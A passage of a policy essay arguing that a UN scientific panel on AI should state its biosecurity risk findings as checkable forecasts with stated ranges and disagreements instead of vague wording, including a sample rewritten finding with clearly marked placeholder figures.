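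A forecast of an epidemic is also hard to check. The chance of ten years without one is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%. A numerical estimate can therefore pass the question about a tenfold risk and still be almost as hard to prove false as "poorly understood".

After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%, and the estimates became noticeably closer together. The evidence may have settled part of the disagreement, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and people tend to move towards a group's view even when the group is wrong.

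The survey therefore supports the concern that a single number would be falsely precise, but it does not justify leaving out the spread of estimates. "Experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than 200" accurately describes ignorance and disagreement, and a minister would learn much more from it than from "remains unclear". Either side would also find it harder to quote misleadingly than the median.

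Information hazards can justify withholding some details, but rarely the results of harmless tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their study of novices might attract the attention of people with bad intentions. They published it anyway, arguing that concealing the evidence would make it harder to govern the technology and develop safeguards. Researchers have an interest in publishing their own work, so their opinion should not be the only one considered. But once a success rate on a harmless task is public, a panel adds little danger by repeating it.

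Wide acceptance is the hardest benefit to measure. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) says the report's 40 authors come from all five UN regional groups. They include scientists from China, Russia and the United States, whose governments often disagree about AI. A shared text gives diplomats somewhere to start, even if it is vague.

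Budescu and colleagues write that vague probability words can "accommodate disagreements" between experts, but also create an "illusion of communication", because people assume that everyone else understands the words as they do. One panel member might put the annual risk at 0.005% and another at 1%, and both could sign a statement that the risk is poorly understood. Their governments would discover the disagreement only when they had to decide how much to spend. Such wording may be acceptable for starting a conversation, but it is a poor basis for choosing a policy.

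### One finding rewritten

A panel can avoid much of the false precision by forecasting something that researchers can check. A laboratory can repeat a trial with newer models, but nobody can rerun an epidemic to see how often it happens. The UN Panel could have based its finding on such a trial. In the version below, the italicized figures and date are invented placeholders, and the other figures come from published studies.

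> AI developers have released models that perform very well on tests of practical biology. One model from 2025 outscored 94% of experts at laboratory troubleshooting. We are less sure how much these models help people without laboratory training. In the largest trial, which used models from mid-2025, 5% of novices with AI and 7% of those with only the internet completed a set of harmless laboratory tasks within eight weeks. If researchers repeated the trial with the best models available in *June 2026*, we think there is an *80%* chance that between *5%* and *20%* of the AI group would succeed. *Five* of our 40 members expect a higher figure because newer models give better advice. *Three* expect AI to make no difference because beginners mainly lack manual skill. We do not know how well these tasks predict success at making a weapon. *Two* developers declined to share relevant results with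 us.

This version names the actors, the task, the baseline and the period. It distinguishes what nobody knows from what the members dispute and what companies have withheld. It also starts with the developers, as Salvaggio advises.

A new trial could count against the panel's forecast. If the AI group again had 77 people, fewer than four or more than 15 successes would fall outside the forecast range. The forecast allows a one-in-five chance of this, so a single miss would not prove that the members had judged badly, but several misses in the same direction would be good evidence of it.

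The panel could base its range on existing forecasts. In the follow-up survey, Parry and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers repeated the trial in 2026. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%.

With 77 people, however, only a result of exactly five successes would fall between those two figures. The range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, and each of them was presumably much less certain than the range suggests. A panel that printed "6% to 7.5%" without explaining this would create the false precision its defenders fear. The rewritten finding therefore attaches a probability to the range.

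A drawback of the rewrite is that it is mostly about harmless laboratory work, whereas the original sentence is about developing and deploying biological agents. The forecast would not change even if the danger became ten times greater because attackers could obtain materials more easily. The panel would need separate findings on materials and on experts, for which there is much less evidence.

The new version is also about four times as long as the original, at around 150 words. An editor would probably cut it, and a headline such as "UN says up to 20% of beginners could succeed with AI" would be badly misleading. The panel could reduce this risk by writing its own short version that leaves out the forecast: "AI does well on biology tests, but the largest trial found no clear benefit for beginners in the laboratory."

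The members might also fail to agree on a range, or agree on one so wide that no plausible trial could contradict it. A forecast of 0% to 60%, for instance, would be barely more informative than "poorly understood". But readers could see from it how little the panel would commit to, which is hard to tell from the present wording.
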